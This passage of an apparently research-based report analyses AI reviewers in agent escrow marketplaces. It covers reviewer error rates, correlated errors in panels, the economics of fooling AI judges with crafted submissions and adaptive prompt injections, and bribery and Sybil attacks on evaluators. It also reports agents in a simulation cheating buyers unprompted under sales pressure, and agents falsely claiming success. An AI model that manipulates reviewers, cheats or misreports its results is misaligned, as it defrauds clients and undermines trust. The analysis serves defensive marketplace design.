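Collusion against escrow is one of the less directly supported attack paths in Mao and colleagues' review. The two works they cite as direct support describe escrow protocols that use evaluators, but neither reports an attack. The review lists four ways to attack an evaluator system: bribing an evaluator, flooding the selection pool with fake ones, controlling both the evaluator and the worker, and slipping a malicious evaluator into a job as it is assigned. All four require a dishonest evaluator. Mao and colleagues do not list fooling an honest evaluator with a crafted submission,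 although they rank injected text that triggers a signed transaction among the most immediate risks of deploying these agents.

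## How often reviewers err, alone and in panels

AI reviewers approve bad work and reject good work even when nobody tries to manipulate them. An operator needs to know how often this happens, partly because an attacker can rely on the errors the reviewer already makes.

### Fourteen models and 120 answers

Sun and colleagues took 120 chatbot answers, each to a different request, from HelpSteer2, a public collection in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They chose 24 answers at each rating and treated those rated 3 or 4 as good enough to pay for, which gave them 48 good answers and 72 bad ones. Fourteen models then scored the answers against a rubric without seeing the human ratings, and a score of at least 3 counted as approval.

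The table shows the results for four Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The last row is for comparison.

| Reviewer | Bad answers approved (of 72) | Good answers not approved (of 48) | Right decisions (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 | 59 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 | 82 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 | 79 |
| Refusing everything | 0 | 48 | 72 |

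Models further down the list approved fewer bad answers but refused more good ones. The 9B model showed better judgement than the 4B model, approving nine fewer bad answers and refusing only two more good ones. Qwen3.6 Plus was mainly stricter than the 9B model, approving three fewer bad answers but refusing six more good ones. Even the 9B model made only ten more right decisions than a program that refuses everything.

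The share of payments that goes to bad work also depends on how much of the submitted work is bad. The 9B model approved 48 answers, of which 19 (40 percent) were bad, from a sample in which 60 percent of the answers were bad. If only one submission in ten were bad and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 5 percent of its approvals would be wrong.

Some models often gave no usable verdict, which under ERC-8183 leaves even good work unpaid. GLM-5.3 gave no usable score for 39 of the 120 answers. In 38 of those cases, it reached a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) that covered both its reasoning and its final response. For the small model Ministral 3 3B, the looser of the two parsers mentioned earlier recovered 65 scores, including approvals of 21 good answers and 27 bad ones.

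In their escrow test, Sun and colleagues settled every decision twice, once with each parser, for 3,840 settlements. The strict parser led to 952 payments and the looser one to 1,019. The contract always followed the decision it was given, so it neither added nor caught errors.

These error rates don't carry over directly to paid work. They are based on helpfulness ratings rather than contract terms, and if people gave an answer a 2 and the model gave it a 3, the "false approval" may only be a difference of taste. Eight of the 14 models were also small enough for the researchers to run locally.

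Newer models struggle to reproduce the same kind of ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three lower-priced models from 2026 on a sample from HelpSteer2. The models matched the exact human rating 39 to 55 percent of the time, while a constant guess that ignored the answer matched it 60 percent of the time. (Guessing would do much worse on Sun and colleagues' sample, which has equal numbers of answers at each score.)

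### Why error rates differ so much

Three other studies tested AI reviewers on work closer to a paid job. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, had GPT-6 Luna check spreadsheets, reports and slide decks against detailed rubrics. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) pooled six models' verdicts on whether programs were correct. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested reviewers on patches (proposed changes to existing software) and on conversations between AI agents and simulated customers.

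| Work under review | Reviewer | Bad work approved | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional files, per criterion | GPT-6 Luna | 7.1% | 2.1% |
| Programs | Six models, pooled | 1.0% | 10.6% |
| Software patches | GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| Software patches | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| Software patches | GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| Customer-service conversations | GPT-6 Sol | 7% | 79% |
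| Customer-service conversations | GPT-5 mini | 57% | 19% |

The low error rates for professional files took a lot of preparation. An experienced professional spent three to eight hours per task collecting the input files, solving the task and writing a rubric. The rubrics averaged 71 criteria, each stating the expected value or property, so GPT-6 Luna only had to look for it in the delivered file. A client who could write such a rubric for the pump report would already know the twenty prices.

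A small chance of error on each criterion can also add up to a large chance of error on the whole job. Suppose the pump report has 60 criteria (a name, a price and a source for each supplier) and meets all of them. If the reviewer has an independent 2.1 percent chance of wrongly failing each one, and payment requires all 60, it will refuse this perfect report about 72 percent of the time. Requiring only 54 of the 60 would nearly eliminate these refusals, but the client would pay for reports with six wrong entries.

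Reviewers approved far more bad patches than bad programs. Li's judges saw a description of the problem and the patch but couldn't run the software, so they had to guess whether the patch would pass the tests. Some of their apparent mistakes were probably errors in the tests. When Li showed GPT-5.5 the maintainers' own fix, it disputed the test result for 23 percent of the failed patches that most judges had accepted. But adjusting for such disputes lowered the average false approval rates by only 2 to 4 points. The workers' own claims didn't explain the high rates either, since showing the judges an agent's closing message changed false approvals by at most 1.5 points in either direction.

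GPT-6 Sol was lenient with patches but rejected 79 percent of the successful conversations. A conversation counted as successful if the company's database ended up in the right state, but the judges had to decide whether the agent had also followed company policy. That policy said an agent should not use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. GPT-6 Sol cited this rule in almost a third of its rejections of successful conversations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A client who cares about the rule would call those rejections correct, so the measured error rate depends on what the two sides agreed.

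The operator's prompt also affects how often a reviewer errs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, false rejections rose from 10.6 to 16.0 percent when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, while false approvals hardly changed. Explanations may still help workers understand a verdict.

Many wrong approvals are ordinary mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when AI agents carried out tasks on phones, judges accepted failures because the final screen looked right, because the agent had done part of the task, or because they overlooked a condition such as "cheapest" or a particular date. A dishonest worker could deliberately produce any of these failures.

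More capable workers also produce more convincing failures. Among Li's 35 coding agents, the more often an agent succeeded, the more likely the judges were to approve its failed patches, even compared with other agents' failures on the same task (average rank correlation 0.82). One judge, GPT-6 Sol, approved 2 percent of one agent's failed patches and 69 percent of another's. An operator who measured a reviewer's errors on last year's workers may therefore underestimate how much bad work it will approve from this year's more capable ones.

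A worker may be able to get a rejected file approved by resubmitting it unchanged. When Li's judges reviewed the same patch again later, 8 to 12 percent of their verdicts changed. If a marketplace allows unlimited attempts, some bad work will pass because the worker keeps submitting it.

### Adding more reviewers

Some operators ask several models and combine the votes. A developer in Ethereum's discussion thread describes an evaluator that sent a test submission to Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. Two models confirmed the work and one rejected it. The resulting score of 0.667 was below the threshold of 0.700, so the evaluator refused the job. If the three votes count equally, that threshold requires all three models to confirm the work. The developer calls the thresholds "pragmatic starting points, not empirically calibrated". The number of models rises with the price of the job, from two cheap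 ones for a ten-cent query to four or five for a 10,000-dollar contract.

Sun and colleagues' panels show how much the voting rule matters. Qwen3.5 9B alone approved 19 bad answers. When they paired it with Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, and required both to approve, the pair still approved 17. Gemma blocked the other two by failing to return a usable vote, not by objecting to them.

They then added Ministral 3 3B to the panel. Under unanimity, false approvals fell from 17 to 13, but the panel also withheld approval from more good answers and left more cases undecided. Under majority vote, false approvals rose from 17 to 34, because approval from Ministral and either of the other reviewers was now enough. A lenient reviewer can therefore do far more harm when two votes out of three are enough than when everyone must agree.

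The researchers also tried every panel of one, three, five or seven of the eight local models under majority vote. With the looser parser, the median number of bad answers approved was 44 to 45 out of 72 at every panel size. Single models approved from 19 to 67, and seven-member panels from 42 to 50. A large panel therefore protected against picking the worst model but did much worse than the best one. Five of the eight models approved more than half of the bad answers on their own, so they could easily outvote the stricter ones.

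A panel of models may be little or no more accurate than the best single model. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge, and debate between models never beat the strongest participant working alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A panel still offers some protection against a bad choice when the operator doesn't know in advance which model is best.

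### How correlated errors shrink a panel

Let n be the number of reviewers and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always err together. The effective size of the panel, meaning the number of independent reviewers whose average vote would vary as much, is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Suppose each of five reviewers wrongly approves 10 percent of bad submissions. If their errors are independent, at least three of the five will approve the same bad submission about 0.9 percent of the time. If the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is r = 0.3, then when one reviewer is wrong, another is wrong 37 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, and the panel's effective size falls from 5 independent reviewers to 5 / 2.2, or about 2.3.

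How often the majority is wrong depends on how the errors cluster, so the panel's effective size does not determine it. Sun and colleagues construct an unfavourable case in which, with probability r, all reviewers share a single judgement, which is wrong with probability e. Otherwise, they judge independently. The whole panel is therefore wrong at least r × e of the time, however many members it has. With r = 0.3 and e = 0.1, adding reviewers cannot bring the error rate below 3 percent. Five reviewers would reach a wrong majority about 3.6 percent of the time, which is still better than one reviewer's 10 percent.

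Other patterns of error could be better or worse. If an operator knows only that five reviewers each err 10 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.3, the upper bound that Sun and colleagues derive for a wrong majority is about 20 percent. That is higher than the error rate of a single reviewer, so the formula can't prove that this panel helps at all. (It covers honest mistakes and doesn't account for bribed members.)

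Measured correlations between reviewers' errors are substantial. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent reviewers. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. Nine independent reviewers with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

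Choosing models from different developers barely helped, because two models from the same developer were only slightly more likely to err together. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. The task was simpler than reviewing a commissioned report, and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so the exact figures may not apply to report reviews.

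Models built in quite different ways can also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language models with Jev, a decision model that returns only probabilities. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. An operator who seeks a second opinion only when the first reviewer is unsure would miss these errors, and a second opinion would seldom have corrected them.

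A crafted submission makes this worse, because the reviewers all read the same file and the worker designed it to mislead them. Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tested older models in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* and found that attacks transferred between models 50.5 to 62.6 percent of the time. If each reviewer errs with probability e, and a second reviewer errs with probability q when the first does, the correlation between their errors is r = (q − e) / (1 − e). Suppose crafted submissions fool each reviewer 10 percent of the time, and those that fool one reviewer fool another 56 percent of the time, about the middle of that range. The correlation is about 0.51, and five reviewers are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

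Maloyan and Namiot nevertheless recommend panels of several models, and their figures give this some support. If two reviewers must both approve a submission, a transfer rate of 50 to 63 percent means the second would block 37 to 50 percent of the submissions that fool the first. The benefit would probably shrink if the attacker knew which models were on the panel and could test the submission on all of them.

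Panels work best when their members err in opposite directions. Li used four judges to compare two customer-service agents, one of which was 9 points more successful at retail tasks. GPT-6 Sol ranked the worse agent higher, while the other three judges overestimated the gap. When Li required three of the four to accept a conversation, the panel's estimate of the gap was off by 0.5 points. On software patches, where the judges all tended to approve failures, a majority of three estimated the differences between agents slightly less accurately than the average single judge. Before paying for a panel, an operator should therefore test whether its members make different mistakes on the kind of work it will review.

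Adding a different method may help more than adding another large model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claimed success on tasks they had failed. With the same amount of human checking, simple statistical classifiers found four to eight times as many of these false claims as the best AI judge.

### Human reviewers

Often the realistic alternative to an AI reviewer is a human reviewer, and humans also disagree. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) compared human and AI verdicts on 60 pieces of healthcare office work. In *GDPval* (2025), experts from many occupations chose the better of two pieces of professional work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared scores for business case studies and counted two graders as agreeing if their scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

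| Source | What the graders judged | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Single criteria in detailed rubrics | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| *HealthAdminBench* | Whether a step succeeded | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| *GDPval* | Which of two pieces of work is better | 71% | 66% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | A score for a case study | 46.7% | 40% |

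People agreed more often when the question was more precise. Models came close to human agreement in every row, so much of the error that people blame on AI reviewers may come from vague criteria. But agreement rates don't show whether reviewers err more in one direction. The automated grader of business cases was on average 6.4 points more lenient than people. In an escrow, that leniency would favour the worker when the work was close to the pass mark.

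People also reject good work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that four open-source maintainers approved only 68 percent of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. Some rejections may reflect different standards rather than mistakes. Even so, a programmer whose payment depended on one such review would face a considerable risk of rejection for work that another maintainer had accepted.

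People on a panel seem to judge more independently than models do. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, while the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. An attacker would also find it harder to rehearse against a human reviewer than against a model that anyone can query. But human judgement is slow and expensive. In *GDPval*, an expert took more than an hour on average for each comparison, which may be reasonable for a 500-dollar report but not for a ten-dollar image.

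## When manipulation is profitable

A worker who could do the job properly will consider not only the chance that bad work gets approved, but also what honest work would earn and what they would lose if they were rejected. A reviewer that approves some bad work therefore may not attract dishonest workers.

### One job, one attempt

In a hypothetical example, a job pays 100 dollars. Proper work costs the worker 40 dollars in time and materials, and the reviewer approves it 90 percent of the time, so honest work earns 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50 dollars on average. A submission crafted to manipulate the reviewer costs 2 dollars. If the reviewer approves it with probability p, it earns 100p − 2 dollars on average, which is more than honest work earns when p exceeds 52 percent.

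If the worker must put down a 30-dollar deposit and loses it on any rejection, the crafted submission earns an average of 100p − 30(1 − p) − 2 dollars, where p is its chance of approval. Honest work earns an average of 47 dollars instead of 50, because one honest submission in ten is rejected and loses the deposit. The approval chance above which manipulation earns more than honest work rises to about 61 percent.

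In general, let P be the payment, D the deposit, h the approval rate for honest work, and c_h and c_m the costs of honest and crafted work. Manipulation pays better than honest work when

p > h − (c_h − c_m) / (P + D).

Each percentage point that false rejections take off h lowers the threshold by one point. If the reviewer approved only 70 percent of honest work, a crafted submission without a deposit would need a 32 percent chance of approval instead of 52. Raising the threshold with deposits also becomes expensive. With h at 90 percent, an 80 percent threshold would require a deposit of 280 dollars, and honest workers would lose an average of 28 dollars per job.

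Someone who can't do the job has no honest earnings to give up, so the crafted submission is worth trying once p exceeds 2 percent without a deposit, or about 25 percent with one. The 30-dollar deposit therefore deters people who never intended to do the work much more than it deters capable workers from cheating.

Measured success rates fall on both sides of these thresholds. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tested profit-seeking injections on AI customer-service agents. The injections succeeded about 56 percent of the time in airline support, and their success rate was at least 28 percentage points lower in every other field. A worker with a 56 percent chance of success would choose manipulation in the example without a deposit and honest work in the example with one. Customer service differs from reviewing work, but two of the reviewers in Li's tests approved failed software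 patches often enough to exceed both thresholds. Those patches, however, were real attempts at the job rather than two-dollar fakes.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A 5 percent chance per attempt becomes about 64 percent over 20 attempts.

In this example, retries make manipulation more profitable than honest work only if they are nearly free. If the worker can send in the same 2-dollar submission 20 times at no further cost, it earns about 62 dollars on average. If every attempt needs a new 2-dollar version, the worker will make about 13 versions on average before succeeding or giving up, and will earn about 38 dollars. Retries also raise an honest worker's earnings, to about 60 dollars, because the reviewer will almost certainly approve good work eventually.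 Charging a deposit that is lost on each rejection removes the advantage of manipulation, because each attempt with a 5 percent chance of success then loses 25.50 dollars on average.

In practice, repeated attempts often help less than the formula implies. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong injections succeeded against that model 4.7 percent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the success rate would have reached about 62 percent after only 20. The chance of success probably varies between cases. If half of all jobs offer a 10 percent chance per attempt and the other half none, the average is 5 percent, but the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at a job is only 44 percent.

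Newer models show a similar gap. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on the model's tests, gives a success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1 percent for one attempt and 20.0 percent within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 38 percent. By contrast, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that attempts on open models were close to independent. Its most effective type of attack had a 50.9 percent chance of success on one attempt and an estimated 99.8 percent chance within ten. Resending one fixed prompt had a chance of about 94 percent.

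The choice of model matters more than these differences. Anthropic reports a later test with harder attacks in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 percent of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8 percent against Opus 5, 9.2 percent against Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24 and 53 percent against most other developers' models. The attacks aimed to cause harmful actions such as stealing data or making unintended payments, so the rates don't measure how often a model would approve a bad pump report. The attackers had also written the attacks for other models and did not revise them for the ones tested.

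### What feedback teaches the attacker

An attacker who learns from each rejection can do better than one who keeps using the same set of tricks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents that read web pages on 1,024 tasks. The original prompt injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 percent of tasks. The researchers then allowed up to 64 attempts per task, with each injection revised based on the agent's responses.

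| Agent's model | Original injection | Up to 64 adapted attempts | 64 independent attempts at the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |

The last column is calculated from the independence formula. Against GPT-5.5, revision helped far more than repetition alone could have. Against Sonnet 5, manipulation still failed on many tasks. It succeeded against the other five agents on 79 to 95 percent of tasks.

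The attacker's goal also made a large difference. Against GPT-5.5, attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those that had to change something in an application. Against Sonnet 5, the success rates were 41 and 8 percent. Because a reviewer's verdict is a kind of answer, an AI that decides whether to approve work may be easier to manipulate than tests of harmful actions suggest.

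Profit also depends on how much the attacker can practice beforehand. The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer models. Anthropic reports that 2.68 percent of its attempts succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 90.93 percent for a version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic considers this threat model highly permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the exact target and risk detection when they make repeated attempts. Both limits are weaker in a marketplace that publishes its criteria and invites resubmissions.

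Searching for a working attack costs money, though often less than honest work. *SecPO* (2026) reports that successful attacks on the open model Qwen3.6-27B took 109 queries and cost 5.92 dollars on average. After the researchers trained the model to resist injections, successful attacks took 227 queries and cost 34.90 dollars. At 34.90 dollars per submission, the threshold in the 100-dollar example would be 85 percent without a deposit, and most workers would do better to complete the job. But these averages exclude spending on failed searches, and an attacker who can reuse a working attack pays for the search only once.

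### One template, many jobs

Suppose an attacker spends 2,000 dollars developing a template that the reviewer approves 20 percent of the time. After a cost of 2 dollars per use, each job earns the attacker 18 dollars on average, well below the 50 dollars from honest work. But the attacker recovers the 2,000 dollars after 112 jobs and makes 16,000 dollars from 1,000 jobs with hardly any labour. If the marketplace recognises and blocks the template after 50 jobs, the attacker loses 1,100 dollars. Early detection can therefore make an attack unprofitable even if the reviewer never improves.

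There is some evidence that attack templates work on many submissions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of attacks on AI judges, describes research in which adding short phrases raised the score of almost any text. Judges that scored each text separately were much more vulnerable than judges that compared two texts, and an escrow reviewer normally has only one submission to score. The review also cites a benchmark in which changing only the judge's prompt template altered its robustness by up to 40 percentage points. An attack template developed for one marketplace may therefore fail at another that uses the same model with different instructions.

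An outsider can reuse text even more cheaply, because a public web page can reach every agent that reads it. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) analyzes the economics of this attack on AI trading agents. Writing a false news item costs less than a cent, and each additional victim costs nothing. The attacker makes only about 10 dollars per agent by trading ahead of the orders the item causes, so the attack becomes lucrative only when many agents read the same feed. A dishonest worker, by contrast, can reuse text only when a client gives them another job.

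That limit is weak if the worker can easily open new accounts. Suppose the marketplace detects 20 percent of crafted submissions and closes the accounts that sent them, and never closes an honest worker's account. If an account is worth 200 dollars in future earnings, the expected loss is 40 dollars, and the threshold in the original example rises from 52 to 92 percent. If a replacement account costs one dollar and gets work just as easily, the threshold barely changes. A deposit works differently because the worker has to pay it again for each new account.

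New identities are plentiful in markets for AI agents. *AgentValve* (2026) counts more than 550,000 agent identities registered in blockchain-based markets by October 2026, but not how many people control them. ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard for agents' identities and reputations, includes a warning about Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many. Its contract stops an agent's registered owner from rating that agent, but the owner may have other accounts. When *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) removed ratings that appeared to come from such attacks, many agents had no valid ratings left.

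Language models also make the accounts harder to link. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a single model that ran several seller identities and wrote listings that differed in content but were equally fraudulent. A worker could vary a submission template in the same way, and a marketplace that looks for repeated wording would miss the reuse.

### Four ways to corrupt a reviewer

A worker who can't fool the model may still be able to corrupt whoever operates it. Mao and colleagues list four attacks on evaluators: bribery, many false identities, collusion and substitution. False identities can work even against a randomly selected panel. An attacker who controls 30 percent of a large pool would hold at least two of three seats about 22 percent of the time. Substitution is possible because the attacker can see a pending blockchain transaction that assigns an evaluator and get another transaction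 processed first.

Unpredictable random selection makes substitution harder, but it doesn't help against an attacker who owns much of the pool. Kleros, a dispute-resolution service, selects jurors in proportion to the money they have staked, so, as Sun and colleagues note, an attacker gains no extra weight by splitting the same stake among a hundred identities. Mao and colleagues also suggest bonds, certificates from secure hardware, and monitoring for evaluators with unusual approval patterns.

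Without a bond, bribery can be very cheap. Sun and colleagues consider an evaluator whose only loss from misconduct is its future income, worth r. A bribe of r compensates it, however much money the escrow holds. For an established evaluator, r might be thousands of dollars, but for a new identity it is close to zero, even if the job is worth 500 dollars. If the client is also the evaluator, it can reject good work without bribing anyone.

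### How large the bond must be

Sun and colleagues derive the bond size that makes bribery unprofitable. Let g be the attacker's gain from a wrongful payment, t the number of approvals needed, b the bond each evaluator deposits for the job, and q the minimum chance that an evaluator who casts a false vote loses that bond.

A false vote costs an evaluator at least q × b on average, so a bribe has to cover at least that much. An attacker who owns the evaluator bears the same loss directly. The payment needs at least t false votes, so a successful attack costs at least t × q × b, and the attacker loses money on average if

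b > g / (t × q).

With g = 500, t = 2 and q = 0.25, the bond must exceed 1,000 dollars. At exactly 1,000 dollars, each false vote costs 250 dollars on average, so the two votes together cost 500 dollars, which equals the attacker's gain. A panel of three evaluators must lock up more than 3,000 dollars in total to protect a 500-dollar job.

| Chance that a false vote is punished (q) | Bond needed per evaluator |
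|---|---|
| 100% | over $250 |
| 25% | over $1,000 |
| 10% | over $2,500 |
| 5% | over $5,000 |
| 1% | over $25,000 |

The result depends on several assumptions, and a real marketplace could easily break some of them. A lost bond must go to someone outside the attacker's group. If the marketplace pays it to a client who is secretly an accomplice, the group loses nothing. Each job also needs its own bond. An evaluator that backs ten simultaneous jobs with one 1,000-dollar bond can cheat on all ten and lose the bond only once, so each job is effectively backed by only 100 dollars.

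The formula also assumes that a false approval brings the evaluator no extra reward. This is not true of ERC-8183's reference code, which pays evaluators only for approvals. If each of the two evaluators earned 5 dollars by approving, the required bond would rise slightly, to 1,020 dollars. Sun and colleagues assume that the gain g is at most the money in escrow, but a worker who wants the approval to improve their reputation may gain more than the fee.

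Finally, the formula assumes that evaluators care only about money and can rely on the briber to pay. Many people would refuse a bribe on principle or distrust the person offering it, so these assumptions probably make the estimate too cautious.

### When nobody can prove a false vote

The value of q depends on how often someone checks a verdict and whether the check can prove that it was wrong. *SYLVA* (2026), a proposed market for AI agents, randomly rechecks 5 to 10 percent of runs and has three other agents repeat a run whenever the customer rejects it. It penalizes the agents that do the work, but a marketplace could check evaluators in the same way. If random checks were the only means of detection and never missed a false vote, q would be 0.05 to 0.10. The bond in the example would then have to exceed 5,000 dollars at the lower rate or 2,500 dollars at the higher one. Customer complaints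 would raise q, but only if customers open the files.

These checks work for a sorting task because anyone can rerun the program and show that the evaluator approved the wrong output. For subjective work, a second reviewer may disagree without proving the first one wrong. The human graders of business case studies mentioned earlier disagreed more often than they agreed. A bribed evaluator who passes a mediocre case study can claim an honest difference of opinion, and a marketplace that punished every disagreement would mostly punish honest evaluators. Sun and colleagues therefore warn that there may be no evidence for a value of q above zero for subjective tasks. As q approaches zero, the required bond grows without limit.

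The pump report falls in between. An investigator could prove that nine suppliers don't exist, so q might be fairly high for an evaluator who approved them, but it would be close to zero for one who approved twenty real suppliers with a useless summary. Writing more of the agreement as checkable facts would make a bond more effective, but only for those facts.

### Why a larger bond doesn't stop deception

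The bond makes bribery expensive because the worker has to compensate the evaluator for knowingly risking it. A worker who deceives an honest evaluator doesn't have to pay that compensation.

Sun and colleagues compare bribery and deception by cost per success, which is the expected cost of an attack divided by its chance of working. A crafted submission that costs 2 dollars and works 5 percent of the time costs 40 dollars per wrongful payment. In the example above, a 1,000-dollar bond raises the cost of bribery to at least 500 dollars, and a 10,000-dollar bond raises it to at least 5,000. Deception still costs 40 dollars, so the attacker will choose it in both cases. Requiring more approvals multiplies the cost of bribery, but it may do much less against deception if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. An attacker could also fool one reviewer and bribe another, which the formula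 doesn't cover.

A bond could still discourage deception indirectly if operators also lost it for honest mistakes, since they would then have a reason to choose better models and test them more thoroughly. But they would need to be paid for the risk. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves bad work in 5 percent of its jobs, and its operator loses a $1,000 bond for a quarter of those mistakes. The operator would lose an average of $12.50 per job, while a 1 percent fee on a $500 job would bring in $5. The operator would then demand a higher fee, leave the market, or have the model reject anything doubtful, including good work.

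## What happens to marketplaces, honest workers and clients

A client who pays 500 dollars for a bad pump report loses that money. If submissions written to manipulate the AI reviewer keep earning money, clients offer less for the next report, and honest workers accept the lower price or leave. Other workers may copy whatever the reviewer approved.

### Lower prices and fewer honest workers

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can destroy a market. Suppose owners value their cars at between 0 and 2,000 dollars, spread evenly, and a buyer would value each car 50% more than its owner does. Every sale could leave both sides better off. But buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones before paying, so all cars sell at one price, p. Owners whose cars are worth more than p to them keep them. The cars still on offer are worth p/2 to their owners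 on average, and so 0.75p to a buyer. Nobody will pay p for that, and lowering the price only leads more owners of good cars to keep them.

An AI reviewer should prevent this by keeping bad work out, so the outcome depends on how well it does that. Suppose a good pump report is worth 500 dollars to the client and a bad one is worth nothing. An honest report costs the worker 270 dollars to produce and has a 90 percent chance of approval, so honest workers need a price of at least 300 dollars. If a share b of all submissions is bad, and the reviewer approves a share a of those, the good share of approved work is

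G = 0.9(1 − b) / (0.9(1 − b) + ab).

The client pays only for approved reports, so it will offer at most 500 × G.

| Bad share of submissions (b) | Bad work approved (a) | Good share of approved work (G) | Most the client would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 95% | $477 |
| 30% | 50% | 81% | $404 |
| 60% | 50% | 55% | $273 |

Crafted submissions work better in the second row than in the first, and nothing else changes. This could cost every honest worker 73 dollars per approved report. In the third row, the client's best offer is below the 300 dollars that honest workers need, so they leave. Only bad work remains, and the client stops buying.

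Workers can change the quality of what they sell, whereas a car's quality is fixed. In the previous section's example of a 100-dollar job, manipulation paid better than honest work once its chance of approval exceeded 52 percent. If the price falls to 80 dollars, that threshold drops to 42.5 percent. Lower prices can therefore make some capable workers dishonest and drive others away.

These effects occur only if clients find out roughly how much of the work they pay for is bad. If they never open the files, they have no reason to lower their offers, and they keep losing money. Clients who rehire workers they trust are also less exposed than Akerlof's buyers.

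Evidence from online labour markets shows how far quality can differ between platforms, but includes little about prices. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid Americans on two platforms $1.25 for the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They suspected AI use by 8 percent of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, and by 83.7 percent of 49 on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They suspected anyone who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted to using AI. They could not confirm these suspicions. About 41 percent of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together.

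These figures, from July and August 2025, show that clients can offer the same pay for the same task in two markets and get very different work. They don't measure manipulation of AI reviewers, because the researchers examined the answers themselves and paid everyone, and a participant who uses a chatbot isn't necessarily trying to fool anybody. The comparison also suggests that dissatisfied clients may leave instead of lowering their offers. According to Xu and Malkin, many academic researchers had already moved from MTurk to other platforms over concerns about data quality, years before language models became a problem.

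A simulation comes closer to testing whether cheating pays. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a second-hand market in which 100 AI agents bought, sold and rated one another. After 30 simulated days, they copied the market and had 20 of the agents continue for a week under different instructions. The agents earned an average of $20 each that week under ordinary instructions and $33 when told to exploit other traders. Most of the gain came from selling items the agents had never owned.

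The researchers then recalculated earnings, assuming that any inspection before confirmation would expose a missing or misdescribed item and that the buyer would refuse it. Earnings were $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to cheat, so reliable inspection removed nearly all of the advantage of cheating. An AI reviewer is meant to provide that kind of inspection, but one that a worker can fool would remove less of the advantage. The simulation doesn't show whether, over a longer period, honest sellers would have left or buyers would have offered less.

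The agents also tried to cheat more often under pressure, without being told to. When Wang and colleagues added sales targets and deadlines, attempts to promise the same item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107. Workers who need more jobs to make up for lower prices might put similar pressure on their agents.

### A good record built on bad work

Clients can avoid some bad workers by checking their records, but false approvals improve those records. Ethereum's draft ERC-8183 recommends counting a completed job in favour of the worker and, optionally, the evaluator, so an evaluator can gain reputation from a job on which the worker fooled it. The draft also suggests that software could bar workers with low reputations from jobs, require extra safeguards for them, or choose evaluators by reputation. A dishonest worker with enough false approvals would avoid the bar and the extra safeguards,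 and the evaluator that gave those approvals could be chosen for more jobs.

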